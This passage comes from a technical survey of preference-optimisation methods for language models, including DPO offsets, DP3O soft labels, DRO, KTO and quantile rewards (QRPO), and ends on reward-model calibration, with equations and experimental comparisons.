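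Amini and colleagues mostly set the offset to the logarithm of the score gap. This compresses large gaps, so a gap of 8 gives an offset of 2.1. It also makes the offset negative for any gap below 1. For example, a gap of 0.1 gives an offset of −2.3, which cuts the pair's initial gradient weight from 0.5 to 0.09. In their experiment on film reviews, a sentiment classifier scored negative reviews between 0 and 0.5 and positive ones between 1.5 and 2. Two reviews with the same sentiment always had a negative offset because their scores differed by at most 0.5, while the largest possible positive offset was 0.69. Much of the method's effect in this experiment may have come from reducing the weight of near-ties.

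In the film-review experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2 Large with each method at many values of beta and looked for the runs with the best trade-off between positive sentiment and divergence from the reference policy. With 5,000 or 10,000 preference pairs, all of the best runs used the offset, and with 7,500 pairs two thirds did. In a second experiment, they trained GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, to write less toxic text. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO hardly reduced toxicity, while the offset method cut it almost in half. The two methods' results were closer with 10,000 pairs.

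The gains were smaller in a summarisation test, where human quality ratings on a seven-point scale supplied the offsets. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 chose the offset method's summaries over DPO's between 48% and 62% of the time, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed in the model's writing. The test still shows that researchers can set margins without a reward model, using the strength ratings that many projects collect and then discard.

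Other methods set margins without a judge's estimate of how strong each preference is. SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference policy, uses the same margin for every pair. *AlphaDPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces this constant with a margin that is larger for pairs the policy already separates widely, relative to the reference policy. The method reached a length-controlled win rate of 58.7% on AlpacaEval 2, so an adaptive margin can work well without external scores. However, the margin depends on the policy's own confidence, which may be high even when people consider the two responses about equally good.

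### Weighting pairs by their soft labels

Furuta, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, use the soft label to weight a pair. They replace the winner's probability in the DPO loss with a weighted geometric average of both responses' probabilities, $\pi(y_1\mid x)^{p}\,\pi(y_2\mid x)^{1-p}$, and the loser's with the same expression with the weights swapped. Taking logarithms and subtracting leaves a single extra factor:

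$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GDPO}} = -\log\sigma\big((2p-1)\,\Delta\big).$$

When $p$ is 0.5, the factor is zero, so the pair has no effect. For score gaps of 0.1, 1.5 and 8, the factors are 0.05, 0.64 and 0.999, respectively.

The initial pull is $(2p-1)/2 = p-\tfrac12$, the same as for the soft-label loss. The two methods differ only as training continues. The table shows a pair with a score gap of 1.5 as the winner's lead grows.

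| Loss | Pull at a lead of 0 | At 1.5 | At 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Offset of 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Geometric averaging | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Soft label | 0.32 | 0 | −0.18 |
| Squared error | 1.50 | 0 | −3.50 |

Geometric averaging has no finite target either, so it slows the drift towards DPO's degenerate solutions but does not remove them. Furuta and colleagues see the missing target as an advantage because, they argue, a policy that predicts preferences accurately does not necessarily write the best text.

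A toy problem with 100 possible actions, in which higher-numbered actions have higher rewards, illustrates this. The training data have two peaks, one of them in the low-reward region. Training with the soft-label loss captured the preferences accurately, but the resulting policy's most likely action was still at the low-reward peak. DPO and geometric averaging moved the policy towards high-reward actions. This result depends on the strength of the KL penalty, though. Because the penalty discourages movement, a policy that stays near a common but poor action is correctly following its objective, and a smaller beta would also have moved it further.

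Their experiments on language models used PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, as the policy. The soft labels came from the probabilities that the larger PaLM 2-L assigned to "(1)" and "(2)" when asked which response was better. On popular preference datasets, most of these labels were between 0.95 and 1, so soft labels could add little. The researchers therefore built new pairs with less clear preferences. The table shows how often each trained policy beat GPT-4 or PaLM 2-L at writing plans for everyday tasks, again judged by PaLM 2-L.

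| Loss | Wins against PaLM 2-L | Wins against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 83.2% | 66.2% |
| Soft label | 76.0% | 35.7% |
| Geometric averaging | 85.5% | 72.4% |

The soft-label loss did much worse than DPO, even though its policy was the most accurate on average at predicting which of two plans the judge would prefer. It also did worse than DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, but by smaller margins. Geometric averaging worked best with a beta of 0.3, compared with 0.1 for DPO. The larger beta restores the influence of clear preferences, which the extra factor had reduced, while near-ties still have little influence.

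### Using a preference model to reduce variance

Replacing human labels with a reward model's probabilities removes noise but adds the reward model's errors. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), which is meant to reduce the noise without adding those errors. VRPO keeps the human labels and uses a separate preference model to cancel some of the noise in those labels.

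According to Zhang, VRPO uses the preference model and extra responses sampled from the reference policy to build a control variate, a quantity that tends to rise and fall with a noisy measurement and whose average is easier to estimate. Subtracting the control variate from the measurement and adding back its average cancels some of the noise without changing the expected result. In VRPO, the noisy measurement is the loss on human labels, and the preference model can estimate that loss on any number of extra pairs without new labels.

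If the original pairs and the extra ones come from the same distribution, errors in the preference model cancel on average. A poor model then reduces the noise less but doesn't bias the policy the way a wrong soft label would. Ye and colleagues prove that when the main reward or preference model has the wrong form, VRPO lowers the variance and mean squared error of the estimated parameters. It also brings the resulting policy closer to the best achievable one.

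### Mixing human labels with soft labels

Distilled Preference Probability Policy Optimization (DP3O), which Zhang developed with Wenzhuo Zhou and Hengrui Cai, takes a weighted average of the DPO loss and the soft-label loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DP3O}} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}}.$$

The procedure trains a reward model on the labelled pairs, uses it to calculate a soft label for each of the same pairs, and then trains the policy. Both losses are cross-entropies, so their mixture is a cross-entropy with a single label, $\alpha + (1-\alpha)p_w$, where $p_w$ is the reward model's probability for the response the annotator chose.

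Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5. If the annotator chose A in the running example, A's label is 0.91 and its target lead is 2.3. If the annotator chose B, which the reward model gives an 18% chance, B's label is 0.59 and its target lead is 0.37. The human judgement then overrides the reward model, but only slightly. The target is finite for any $\alpha$ below 1.

Zhang's theory describes what the mixture gains and risks. A single hard label is a coin toss weighted by the true preference, so another annotator might have reversed it. If the reward model knew the true probabilities, replacing the labels with them would lower the variance of the average loss, except in degenerate cases such as when every preference is certain. With an imperfect reward model $\hat p$, the true risk $R(\pi)$ is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

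$$\hat R(\pi) + O\!\left(\sqrt{\hat V\,\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}\right) + O\big((1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\|\hat p - p^*\|\big).$$

Here $\hat R$ is the average DP3O loss on $n$ training pairs, $\hat V$ is its variance, $\Pi$ is a finite set of possible policies and $p^*$ is the true preference probability. The middle term measures the effect of noise and shrinks as the dataset grows. The last term is a bias from the reward model's errors, which shrinks only if the reward model improves. DPO has no such bias because its $\alpha$ is 1, but its variance is usually higher.

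Soft labels should therefore help most when labels are few or noisy and the reward model is accurate. Because the bound's constants are unspecified, developers cannot use it to choose $\alpha$. The bound also assumes that the reward model is fixed in advance, although DP3O trains the reward model and the policy on the same labels.

### Results with a known judge

Zhang tested DP3O in the controlled setting described earlier, with 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policies and the gold reward model as the judge. The average win rate is the mean of the two comparisons in the table.

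| Method | Against reference policy | Against preferred responses | Average win rate | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 71.18% | 38.16% | 54.67% | 0.91 |
| DPO | 78.62% | 47.90% | 63.26% | 0.92 |
| Distilled DPO | 79.51% | 49.66% | 64.59% | 1.54 |
| DP3O | 82.65% | 53.24% | 67.95% | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 84.30% | 61.09% | 72.69% | 2.67 |

DP3O did better than every other offline method. It beat distilled DPO by 3.4 points with the same kind of reward model and almost the same training time, which suggests that probabilities are better targets than raw score gaps. However, every method used the same learning rate and beta, and squared error produces gradients of a different size, so tuning each method separately might have changed the difference.

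cDPO's result shows that softening every label equally is not enough. Zhang set its error rate to 30%, roughly the rate at which the gold reward model's random labels contradicted its own ranking. This gave every pair the same target lead of 0.85, and the average win rate was almost nine points below DPO's. DP3O beat DPO at every tested value of $\alpha$ below 1, including zero, where it uses only soft labels. Results were worse when the soft labels came from a DPO policy's implicit reward instead of a reward model.

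Iterative DPO's average win rate is 4.74 points higher than DP3O's, although Zhang calls their performance "comparable". That gap is larger than the one between DP3O and DPO, and it grows to nearly eight points against the preferred responses. But DP3O takes 42% less time, and iterative DPO was still behind it after two rounds, at 61.84%, taking the lead only in the third. Soft labels also helped when the policy generated new responses. An iterative version of DP3O reached 74.25%, 1.56 points above iterative DPO.

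These results conflict with those of Furuta and colleagues, who found that plain soft labels did worse than DPO. The two groups used different policies, judges and tasks. One possible reason is that Furuta and colleagues took their labels from a prompted language model, while Zhang trained a reward model for the purpose.

Zhang compared these sources in another experiment, with a language model as the true judge. DP3O with $\alpha$ at zero won 77.1% of comparisons with the reference policy when a trained reward model supplied the soft labels, and 70.4% when a prompted language model did. The prompted model agreed with the true judge on only 52.2% of pairs, barely better than chance. A policy should learn very little from labels that poor, so something else probably accounts for part of the 70.4% win rate.

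### Results with noisy labels

Zhang then flipped a share of the training labels at random. The table gives average win rates.

| Method | No added noise | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.26% | 49.13% | 37.62% |
| Distilled DPO | 64.59% | 55.26% | 37.83% |
| DP3O | 67.95% | 59.60% | 39.89% |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.69% | 54.40% | 11.33% |

With 30% of the labels flipped, DP3O's lead over DPO grew from 4.7 points to 10.5, and DP3O overtook iterative DPO. With 45% flipped, the labels contained little information and no method did well. DP3O beat the reference policy in 54% of comparisons. Iterative DPO won only 17% of its comparisons with the reference policy, so training had made its policy much worse than the reference.

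The running example suggests why. If people prefer A to B 81.8% of the time and 45% of labels are flipped, A wins only 53.2% of the recorded comparisons. A reward model that fits these labels correctly gives A a lead of 0.13 instead of 1.5. Used as a soft label, this small lead hardly moves the policy. Iterative DPO converts it to the hard label "A beats B" and trains on that at full strength. It repeats this in every round with the responses that an unreliable reward model ranks highest and lowest.

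### Results on chat benchmarks

For a larger test, Zhang trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, using a reward model trained on the same data. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Mistral-7B, length-controlled | Mistral-7B, uncorrected | Llama-3-8B, length-controlled | Llama-3-8B, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4% | 6.2% | 6.2% | 4.6% |
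| DPO | 15.1% | 12.5% | 18.2% | 15.5% |
| Distilled DPO | 16.6% | 12.3% | 17.3% | 14.5% |
| DP3O | 17.6% | 13.1% | 19.3% | 15.3% |

On Mistral-7B, DP3O scored 2.5 points above DPO and 1.0 point above distilled DPO, although Zhang reports the 2.5 points as the improvement over the strongest baseline. On Llama-3-8B, DP3O was 1.1 points ahead of DPO after correcting for length and slightly behind it without the correction. The two methods tied on MT-Bench for both models. Zhang took baseline results from an earlier paper, so differences in training set-up could account for part of these small gaps.

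DP3O had the highest average for both models on six tests of knowledge and reasoning. Training with DP3O still lowered mathematics scores, from 28.1% to 23.5% for Mistral-7B and from 46.3% to 43.3% for Llama-3-8B. DPO lowered them more, to 21.8% and 38.7%.

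## Training on single scored responses

DP3O and the other methods described so far compare responses to the same prompt. In pointwise training, each example contains only a prompt, one response and its score.

### Reasons to drop the pairs

One reason to train on single scored responses is the supply of data. Chatbot users can rate an answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but they rarely see two answers side by side. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* that this feedback is cheaper and far more plentiful than comparisons, which usually come from paid raters. They also expect comparisons to become harder to make as models improve, because raters must choose between two strong answers. Some tasks also have a natural score for a single response, such as the share of tests that a program passes.

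Another reason to train on single scored responses is that a pairwise loss raises one response relative to the other, regardless of how good either is compared with the policy's usual output. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) points out that both responses may be better than that output, in which case the update pushes down a response that the policy should learn from. If both are worse, the update pushes up a response that the policy should avoid. Pairwise training can also lower the probability of both responses and shift the lost probability to text outside the dataset.

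A pointwise target sets how far each response's own probability should move, so lowering both responses together no longer satisfies the loss.

### Why the partition function no longer cancels

For a single response, the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = r(x,y) - \beta\log Z(x).$$

The left side is the implicit reward of the optimal policy. Without a second response, the partition function $Z(x)$ stays on the right side, so the score alone does not determine whether the response's probability should rise or fall. In the running example, A scores 2.0 and $\beta$ is 0.1. A's probability should rise by a factor of $e^{10}$ if $\beta\log Z(x)$ is 1, and fall by the same factor if it is 3.

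Suppose the reference policy can write only five responses, A to E, each with a probability of 20%. Then $Z$ is a sum of five terms, and the missing $\beta\log Z$ is 1.87.

| Response | Score | Target log-ratio | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.30 | 73.1% |
| C | 1.9 | 0.30 | 26.9% |
| B | 0.5 | −13.7 | Almost 0 |
| D | −0.3 | −21.7 | Almost 0 |
| E | −3.0 | −48.7 | Almost 0 |

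A DPO update on "A beats C" lowers the probability of C, even though the optimal policy generates C more often than the reference policy does. An update on "B beats E" raises the probability of B, which the optimal policy almost never generates. Training on every pair would correct these errors, but training on one or two pairs per prompt may not.

Training on pointwise targets also penalizes a failure that pairwise losses miss. In the counterexample by Song and colleagues, nearly a tenth of the probability leaks to an unseen response, yet the pairwise distillation loss is zero. The pointwise squared error is positive but only 0.0001 per response, so it provides only a weak signal for correcting even a large leak.

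### Learning the missing term

Richemond and colleagues' method, Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), trains a second network to predict $\beta\log Z(x)$ from the prompt. They call this prediction the value function, $V(x)$, because $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the highest value that the KL-regularised objective can reach on that prompt. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DRO}} = \frac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(r(x,y) - V(x) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2\right].$$

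The optimal policy and the true value function give a loss of zero. Richemond and colleagues prove that no other pair does, provided the data can include every response that the reference policy can generate. If the loss is zero everywhere, the policy must equal $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ divided by $e^{V/\beta}$. Its probabilities must sum to one, which leaves only one possible value of $V(x)$ for each prompt. Training can therefore update the policy and the value function separately, without enforcing the link between them.

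DRO is meant to use data with just one scored response per prompt. On such data, a value network that memorises the scores can set $V(x)$ equal to each prompt's score, which makes the loss zero without any change to the policy. DRO avoids this only if the value network learns a pattern that holds across similar prompts.

Online reinforcement learning often subtracts a similar baseline from the reward to reduce noise. When the responses come from the current policy, subtracting any number that depends only on the prompt leaves the average update unchanged, so a poor baseline does little harm. In offline training the responses come from another source, and an error in $V(x)$ biases the update. With beta at 0.1, an error of 0.1 in $V(x)$ shifts the target log-ratio of every response to that prompt by 1 nat.

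### KTO and binary feedback

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), another method from 2024, needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each response. Its name refers to the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. KTO compares the implicit reward $\hat r(x,y)$ with a reference point $z$, which it estimates from the average divergence between the policy and the reference policy in each batch. Leaving out optional weights, the loss is

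$$1-\sigma(\hat r - z)\ \text{ for a thumbs-up,}\qquad 1-\sigma(z-\hat r)\ \text{ for a thumbs-down.}$$

A thumbs-up raises the response's probability, and a thumbs-down lowers it. The updates shrink once the implicit reward is far from $z$ on the correct side, but the implicit reward has no finite target. The method also doesn't use a separate value for each prompt. Richemond and colleagues describe this as assuming that the partition function is the same for every prompt in a batch, which they say leads to worse policies.

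To train KTO on scores, a developer has to choose a cutoff above which responses are labeled desirable. If the cutoff is 0.2, response A at 2.0 and response B at 0.5 are both labeled desirable, and the 1.5-point gap between them is lost.

KTO can still do about as well as DPO. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) reports average scores over eight kinds of task. On SmolLM-3B, both methods averaged 4.70, down from 4.84 before preference training. On Llama-3.2-3B, KTO averaged 6.31 and DPO 6.45, compared with 6.33 before. Neither method changed either model's average much, so this test could hardly have shown a difference between them.

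### DRO against KTO

Richemond and colleagues compared DRO and KTO on UltraFeedback, which they turned into a list of entries, each with a prompt, one response and its reward. They rescaled the rewards to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The policies were two versions of T5, an older Google model, with 770 million and 3 billion parameters. For KTO, a response counted as a thumbs-up if its reward was above the batch average. Google's PaLM 2 judged the answers.

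| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DRO against the starting model | 78.9% | 81.5% |
| KTO against the starting model | 67.5% | 78.2% |
| DRO against KTO | 63.4% | 57.5% |

DRO outperformed KTO at both model sizes, but by a smaller margin with the larger model. DRO received the full rewards and KTO only their binary version, so some of DRO's lead may come from the extra information rather than from its value function.

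Richemond and colleagues tried three values of beta for KTO and used the best, 5.0, while running DRO at a default of 1.0. This choice seems to favor KTO, but 5.0 was also the largest value they tried, so a larger one might have worked better still. In a separate test, 1.0 was the best of the same three values for DRO. They did not compare DRO with DPO or train on real user feedback, the kind of data that motivated the method.

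### The cost of a second network

DRO's value function adds a network to train and keep in memory. Richemond and colleagues tried to avoid the extra network by having the policy network produce the values as well. The table shows the smaller T5's win rates against the starting model after a shorter run of 10,000 steps.

| Value function | Separate network | Shared with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Varies within a batch | 76.6% | 55.5% |
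| One value for the whole batch | 72.1% | 57.6% |

Sharing the network removed most of the benefit of training. Using one value for the whole batch did much less harm, lowering performance by 4.5 points when the networks were separate. A rough estimate of the partition function was therefore enough to achieve most of the gain on this dataset, where the rewards were already on a common scale.

The researchers also derived a version of DRO with no value network. For a fixed policy, the best $V(x)$ is the average of the score minus the implicit reward over the dataset's responses to that prompt. Substituting this average into the loss leaves the variance of this difference. With two responses to a prompt, the variance is proportional to the squared-error distillation loss, so DRO without a value function reduces to reward distillation on pairs. With one response per prompt there is no variance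 to measure, so the researchers used the variance across different prompts in a batch. This version could beat the starting model but did less well than the one with two networks.

*DISA* (2026), a paper on online training, identifies a further problem with learning the partition function and the policy together. Both are trained to minimize the same squared error, so a mistake in the partition function passes directly into the policy update, and no separate measurement reveals it. DISA instead estimates the partition function before training, fits a network to the estimates and freezes the network. This approach depends on the estimates being accurate.

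### Estimating the partition function from samples

Matrenok and colleagues begin by rewriting the partition function. It is a sum over all responses, weighted by their reference probabilities, which makes it an average over responses that the reference policy writes:

$$Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\Big].$$

The partition function is an average that depends only on the distribution of reference scores, so two prompts with the same distribution have the same partition function even if their responses differ. A developer could in principle estimate it by sampling some responses, scoring them and computing this average.

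Estimating $\beta\log Z$ from a few sampled responses fails because the exponential gives enormous weight to rare high scores. Suppose the reference scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and beta is 0.1. Then $Z = e^{50}$, so $\beta\log Z$ is 5. Almost all of $Z$ comes from responses scoring around 10, but the reference policy would write one scoring above 10 only about once in $10^{23}$ attempts. The estimate cannot exceed the highest score in the sample, which for ten responses is usually about 1.5. It would then be too low by at least about 3.5, which would shift every target log-ratio by at least about 35 nats.

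For a large number of samples $n$ and a score standard deviation of $s$, the standard deviation of the estimate is

$$\frac{\beta}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{e^{s^2/\beta^2}-1}.$$

Reducing the noise to a reasonable level takes about $e^{100}$ samples per prompt. Matrenok and colleagues put this at roughly $10^{40}$, though $e^{100}$ is closer to $10^{43}$. Real scores don't follow a normal distribution exactly, but any distribution with a long upper tail has the same problem.

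### Quantile rewards

If the distribution of reference scores were known, a formula could replace the sampling. Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) makes it known by changing the reward. It replaces each score with its quantile, the share of the reference policy's responses to that prompt that score no higher:

$$q(x,y) = \Pr_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y')\le r(x,y)\big].$$

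For continuous scores, the quantiles of the reference policy's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. By definition, a tenth of the responses fall in the bottom tenth, another tenth in the next, and so on. This is true for every prompt, every reward model and every reference policy. The partition function for the new reward is therefore a simple integral:

$$Z_q = \int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt = \beta\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big).$$

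With beta at 0.1, $Z_q$ is about 2,203 and $\beta\log Z_q$ is about 0.77. Both are the same for all prompts, so QRPO does not need a value network. Its loss is the squared difference between the implicit reward $\hat r(x,y)$ and a fixed target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{QRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat r(x,y) - [\,q(x,y) - \beta\log Z_q\,]\big)^2\Big].$$

In practice, Matrenok and colleagues replace $\beta\log Z_q$ with $\beta\log\beta + 1$, which avoids computing a very large exponential. The difference is negligible when $\beta$ is 0.1 or less.

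If 80% of the reference policy's responses score no higher than A and 40% score no higher than B, A's target log-ratio is $(0.8-0.77)/0.1$, or about 0.30, and B's is $(0.4-0.77)/0.1$, or about −3.70. The table includes three other quantiles.

| Quantile | Target log-ratio | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −5.70 | Divided by about 300 |
| 0.4 (response B) | −3.70 | Divided by about 40 |
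| 0.77 | 0 | None |
| 0.8 (response A) | 0.30 | Multiplied by 1.35 |
| 1.0 | 2.30 | Multiplied by 10 |

With quantiles as the targets, training can make a response at most about $1/\beta$ times as likely as before. The ratio of A's probability to B's grows by a factor of $e^4$, about 55, compared with 3.3 million when the raw scores are the targets. The same $\beta$ therefore allows much smaller changes with quantiles. Quantiles always lie between 0 and 1, so a developer can keep the same $\beta$ when switching to a reward model with a different scale, unlike with squared distillation.

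### The procedure

QRPO does most of its extra work before training:

1. Collect prompts with at least one response each, from any source.
2. Run the reward model and the reference policy once on every response, and store the score and the log-probability.
3. Sample a few more responses to each prompt from the reference policy and score them too.
4. Set each training response's quantile to the share of these reference scores that are no higher than its own score.
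5. Train the policy on single responses with the squared loss.

The responses from the third step can also serve as training data. Matrenok and colleagues sampled them at a temperature of 1, which leaves the reference policy's probabilities unchanged. In early experiments, a lower temperature made the reference scores less varied and the trained policy worse.

The formula for $Z_q$ assumes that ties are rare. If all the sampled programs for a hard coding problem fail every test, they tie, and each has a quantile of 1. With beta at 0.1, the loss would then push the model to make each failed program ten times as likely. For rewards with fewer than about ten possible values, Matrenok and colleagues derive another version of the formula but do not test it. It estimates the probability of each value by counting, then calculates the partition function from these estimates. Ratings from 1 to 5 would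 need this version, but reward-model scores would not.

*Apertus* describes using QRPO with an adjustment for response length to align models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The developers switched to DPO for *Apertus 1.5*.

### Which responses become more likely

At the start of training, QRPO raises a response's probability only if its quantile is above $\beta\log Z_q$. This threshold is 0.77 when $\beta$ is 0.1, about 0.95 when $\beta$ is 0.01 and about 0.99 when $\beta$ is 0.001. If the training responses come from the reference policy, those settings raise the probabilities of the top 23%, 5% and 1% of responses, respectively, and lower the rest.

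QRPO also often lowers the probability of both responses to a prompt, a behaviour that partly motivated the method. Matrenok and colleagues measured this on a preference dataset in which the chosen responses had an average quantile of about 0.91 and the rejected ones about 0.45. The chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely when beta was 0.1, but both became less likely when beta was between 0.0001 and 0.01. When the training responses came from the reference policy, their overall probability fell at every value of beta tested, up to 0.1.

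In principle, unlike in DPO, these falls have a finite target. That protection is weak at the settings that gave QRPO its best chat results, which included a beta of 0.0003. At that value, A's target log-ratio is about −660, even though A beats 80% of the reference policy's responses. For a 300-token response, reaching that target means dividing each token's probability by about nine. Training would almost certainly end long before that.

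Matrenok and colleagues explain that when training lowers the probability of poor responses more than that of good ones, the policy improves through generalisation. Probability shifts towards still better responses, but the loss doesn't control where it goes. They saw policies improve quickly under a small beta and then deteriorate sharply. For models that must handle many kinds of task, they recommend a larger beta and several rounds of training, with fresh responses from the latest policy in each round. New rounds also keep the quantiles informative, because once a policy is far better than its reference policy, nearly all its responses have quantiles close to 1.

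### The link to best-of-N sampling

Best-of-$N$ sampling gets better answers from a fixed model by generating $N$ responses, scoring them all and keeping the best. QRPO's optimal policy approximates this result with a single response.

The chance that the best of $N$ responses has a quantile near $t$ is proportional to $t^{N-1}$, because the other $N-1$ responses must all score lower. If the reward is $\log q$ instead of $q$, the optimal policy weights each quantile by $e^{(\log t)/\beta} = t^{1/\beta}$. The two expressions are identical when

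$$N = \frac{1}{\beta}+1.$$

With the plain quantile as the reward, the weight is $e^{t/\beta}$ instead. Near the top of the range, $\log t$ is close to $t-1$, so the two weightings almost agree there. A smaller $\beta$ concentrates the policy in that region, which improves the approximation.

When beta is 0.1, $N$ is 11. The average quantile is 0.90 under QRPO's optimal policy and 0.92 under best-of-11 sampling. The two differ more on poor responses. Best-of-11 makes a response at B's quantile of 0.4 about 870 times less likely, while QRPO makes it only 40 times less likely. The best chat runs used a beta of 0.0003, which makes $N$ more than 3,300, so the policy they were trained toward is much further from the starting policy.

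Using $\log q$ would match best-of-$N$ exactly, but it performed slightly worse than the plain quantile in preliminary experiments. Matrenok and colleagues attribute this to the path training takes, since real runs do not reach the optimal policy.

### How many reference samples are enough

Sampling still adds noise to QRPO, but far less than it adds to an estimate of the partition function. With $n$ reference samples, the standard deviation of an estimated quantile is

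$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}.$$

For A, whose true quantile is 0.8, the standard error of the estimated quantile is 0.23 with three samples and 0.09 with twenty. Dividing by a beta of 0.1 gives errors of 2.3 and 0.9 nats in the target log-ratio. These errors are large compared with the target of 0.30, but they average out over many examples because the estimated quantile is correct on average.

With one sample, the quantile can only be 0 or 1. A's target is then 2.30 if A scores at least as high as the reference response, which happens 80% of the time, and −7.70 otherwise. The average is still 0.30. But the reward model then provides no more information than a preference label comparing the training response with one response from the reference policy. The policy still trains on only one of the two, with a target that doesn't require the other.

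Matrenok and colleagues varied the number of reference samples for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, using scores from the reward model ArmoRM. They compared training on responses from the reference policy with training on Magpie-Air, a public dataset of responses from a stronger model.

When the reference policy wrote the training responses, adding reference samples steadily improved the results. The scores of these responses fall throughout the range of reference scores, including the middle, where a quantile estimate is noisiest. With the stronger model's responses, one or three reference samples were enough for nearly the best result. Most of these responses score above almost everything the reference policy writes, so even one comparison usually gives the right answer. At a true quantile of 0.99, the estimate has a fifth as much noise as at 0.5.

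The better source of data depended on beta. At a beta of 0.1, training on the reference policy's own responses needed relatively few reference samples to outperform training on the stronger model's, and it remained better with more samples. At 0.003, the stronger model's responses gave the best results in the study, and the policy's own responses needed many reference samples to come close. The researchers lacked the resources to repeat the training runs, so their error bars cover only the randomness of generating test responses.

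The main QRPO experiments used one reference sample per prompt on Magpie-Air, three on UltraFeedback and twenty on coding problems. QRPO was usually among the best methods on these tasks, so precise quantiles were not necessary for a good policy. But with only one reference sample, each quantile on Magpie-Air was just a win or a loss against that sample, so the result there cannot show that the size of a score helps.

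### What quantiles discard

Even a perfect quantile keeps only the order of the scores. Suppose the reference scores run from 1.9 to 2.1 for one prompt and from −6 to 6 for another. The best response to each prompt gets the same target, although under the Bradley–Terry model people would prefer the best response to the worst about 55% of the time for the first prompt and almost always for the second. Value-based calibration has a similar weakness, but it preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between scores within a prompt.

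Quantiles also lose the size of the differences between scores. If the reference policy wrote A to E equally often, their quantiles would be 1.0 for A, 0.8 for C, 0.6 for B, 0.4 for D and 0.2 for E. A and C differ by 0.1 in score, while D and E differ by 2.7, but both pairs differ by 0.2 in quantile. QRPO would therefore train the policy to make A about seven times as likely as C, although people would prefer A only 52% of the time.

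Discarding sizes can also limit the effect of scoring errors. If the reward model mistakenly gave A a score of 20 instead of 2.0, squared distillation would set an enormous target, but A's quantile would not change. Quantiles are therefore safer when a reward model ranks responses well but exaggerates the differences between them. When the differences are accurate, quantiles discard useful information.

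Developers can partly restore the shape of the scores by applying a function $f$ to the quantile. The partition function is then

$$\int_0^1 e^{f(t)/\beta}\,dt,$$

which a computer can evaluate once for each value of beta, as long as the integral is finite. One choice of $f$, for example, turns the even spread of quantiles into a normal distribution, so that responses at the extremes lie further apart than those in the middle. But the function is the same for every prompt, so it cannot distinguish a prompt whose responses are all about equally good from one whose responses differ widely.

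## Calibration of reward scores

Whether quantiles or score gaps make the better training target depends on how accurate the gaps are, which is a question of calibration. A reward model is calibrated if its predicted win probabilities match how often responses actually win. Among all the pairs in which it gives the first response a probability of 0.8, that response should win 80% of the time. With $g$ as the score gap, this means

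$$\Pr\big(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid \sigma(g)=p\big)=p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

### Accuracy and calibration error

Ranking accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, depends only on the order of the two scores, so it does not test calibration. If a developer multiplies every score by ten, accuracy stays the same, but the predicted chance that A beats B in the running example rises from 82% to 99.99997%.

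The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into bins, often ten, and compares the average prediction in each bin with the observed win rate:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{win rate}_m - \text{average prediction}_m\big|,$$

where $n_m$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$. Suppose 600 pairs have an average prediction of 60% and a win rate of 58%, and another 400 have an average prediction of 90% and a win rate of 80%. The error is then $0.6\times0.02+0.4\times0.10=0.052$.

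*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that also estimate their own uncertainty, points out that the calibration calculation must include each pair in both orders. Preference datasets list the winner first, so if only that order were used, the first response would win 100% of the time in every bin.

A reward model that gives every pair a 50% chance has a calibration error of zero but cannot rank anything, so a low calibration error does not make a reward model useful. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), a study of models that score steps of reasoning, describes this weakness and also uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Always predicting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. For pairs like A and B, correctly predicting 82% gives 0.15. Even a correct probability doesn't bring the score to zero, because the outcome remains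 uncertain.

### Measured errors

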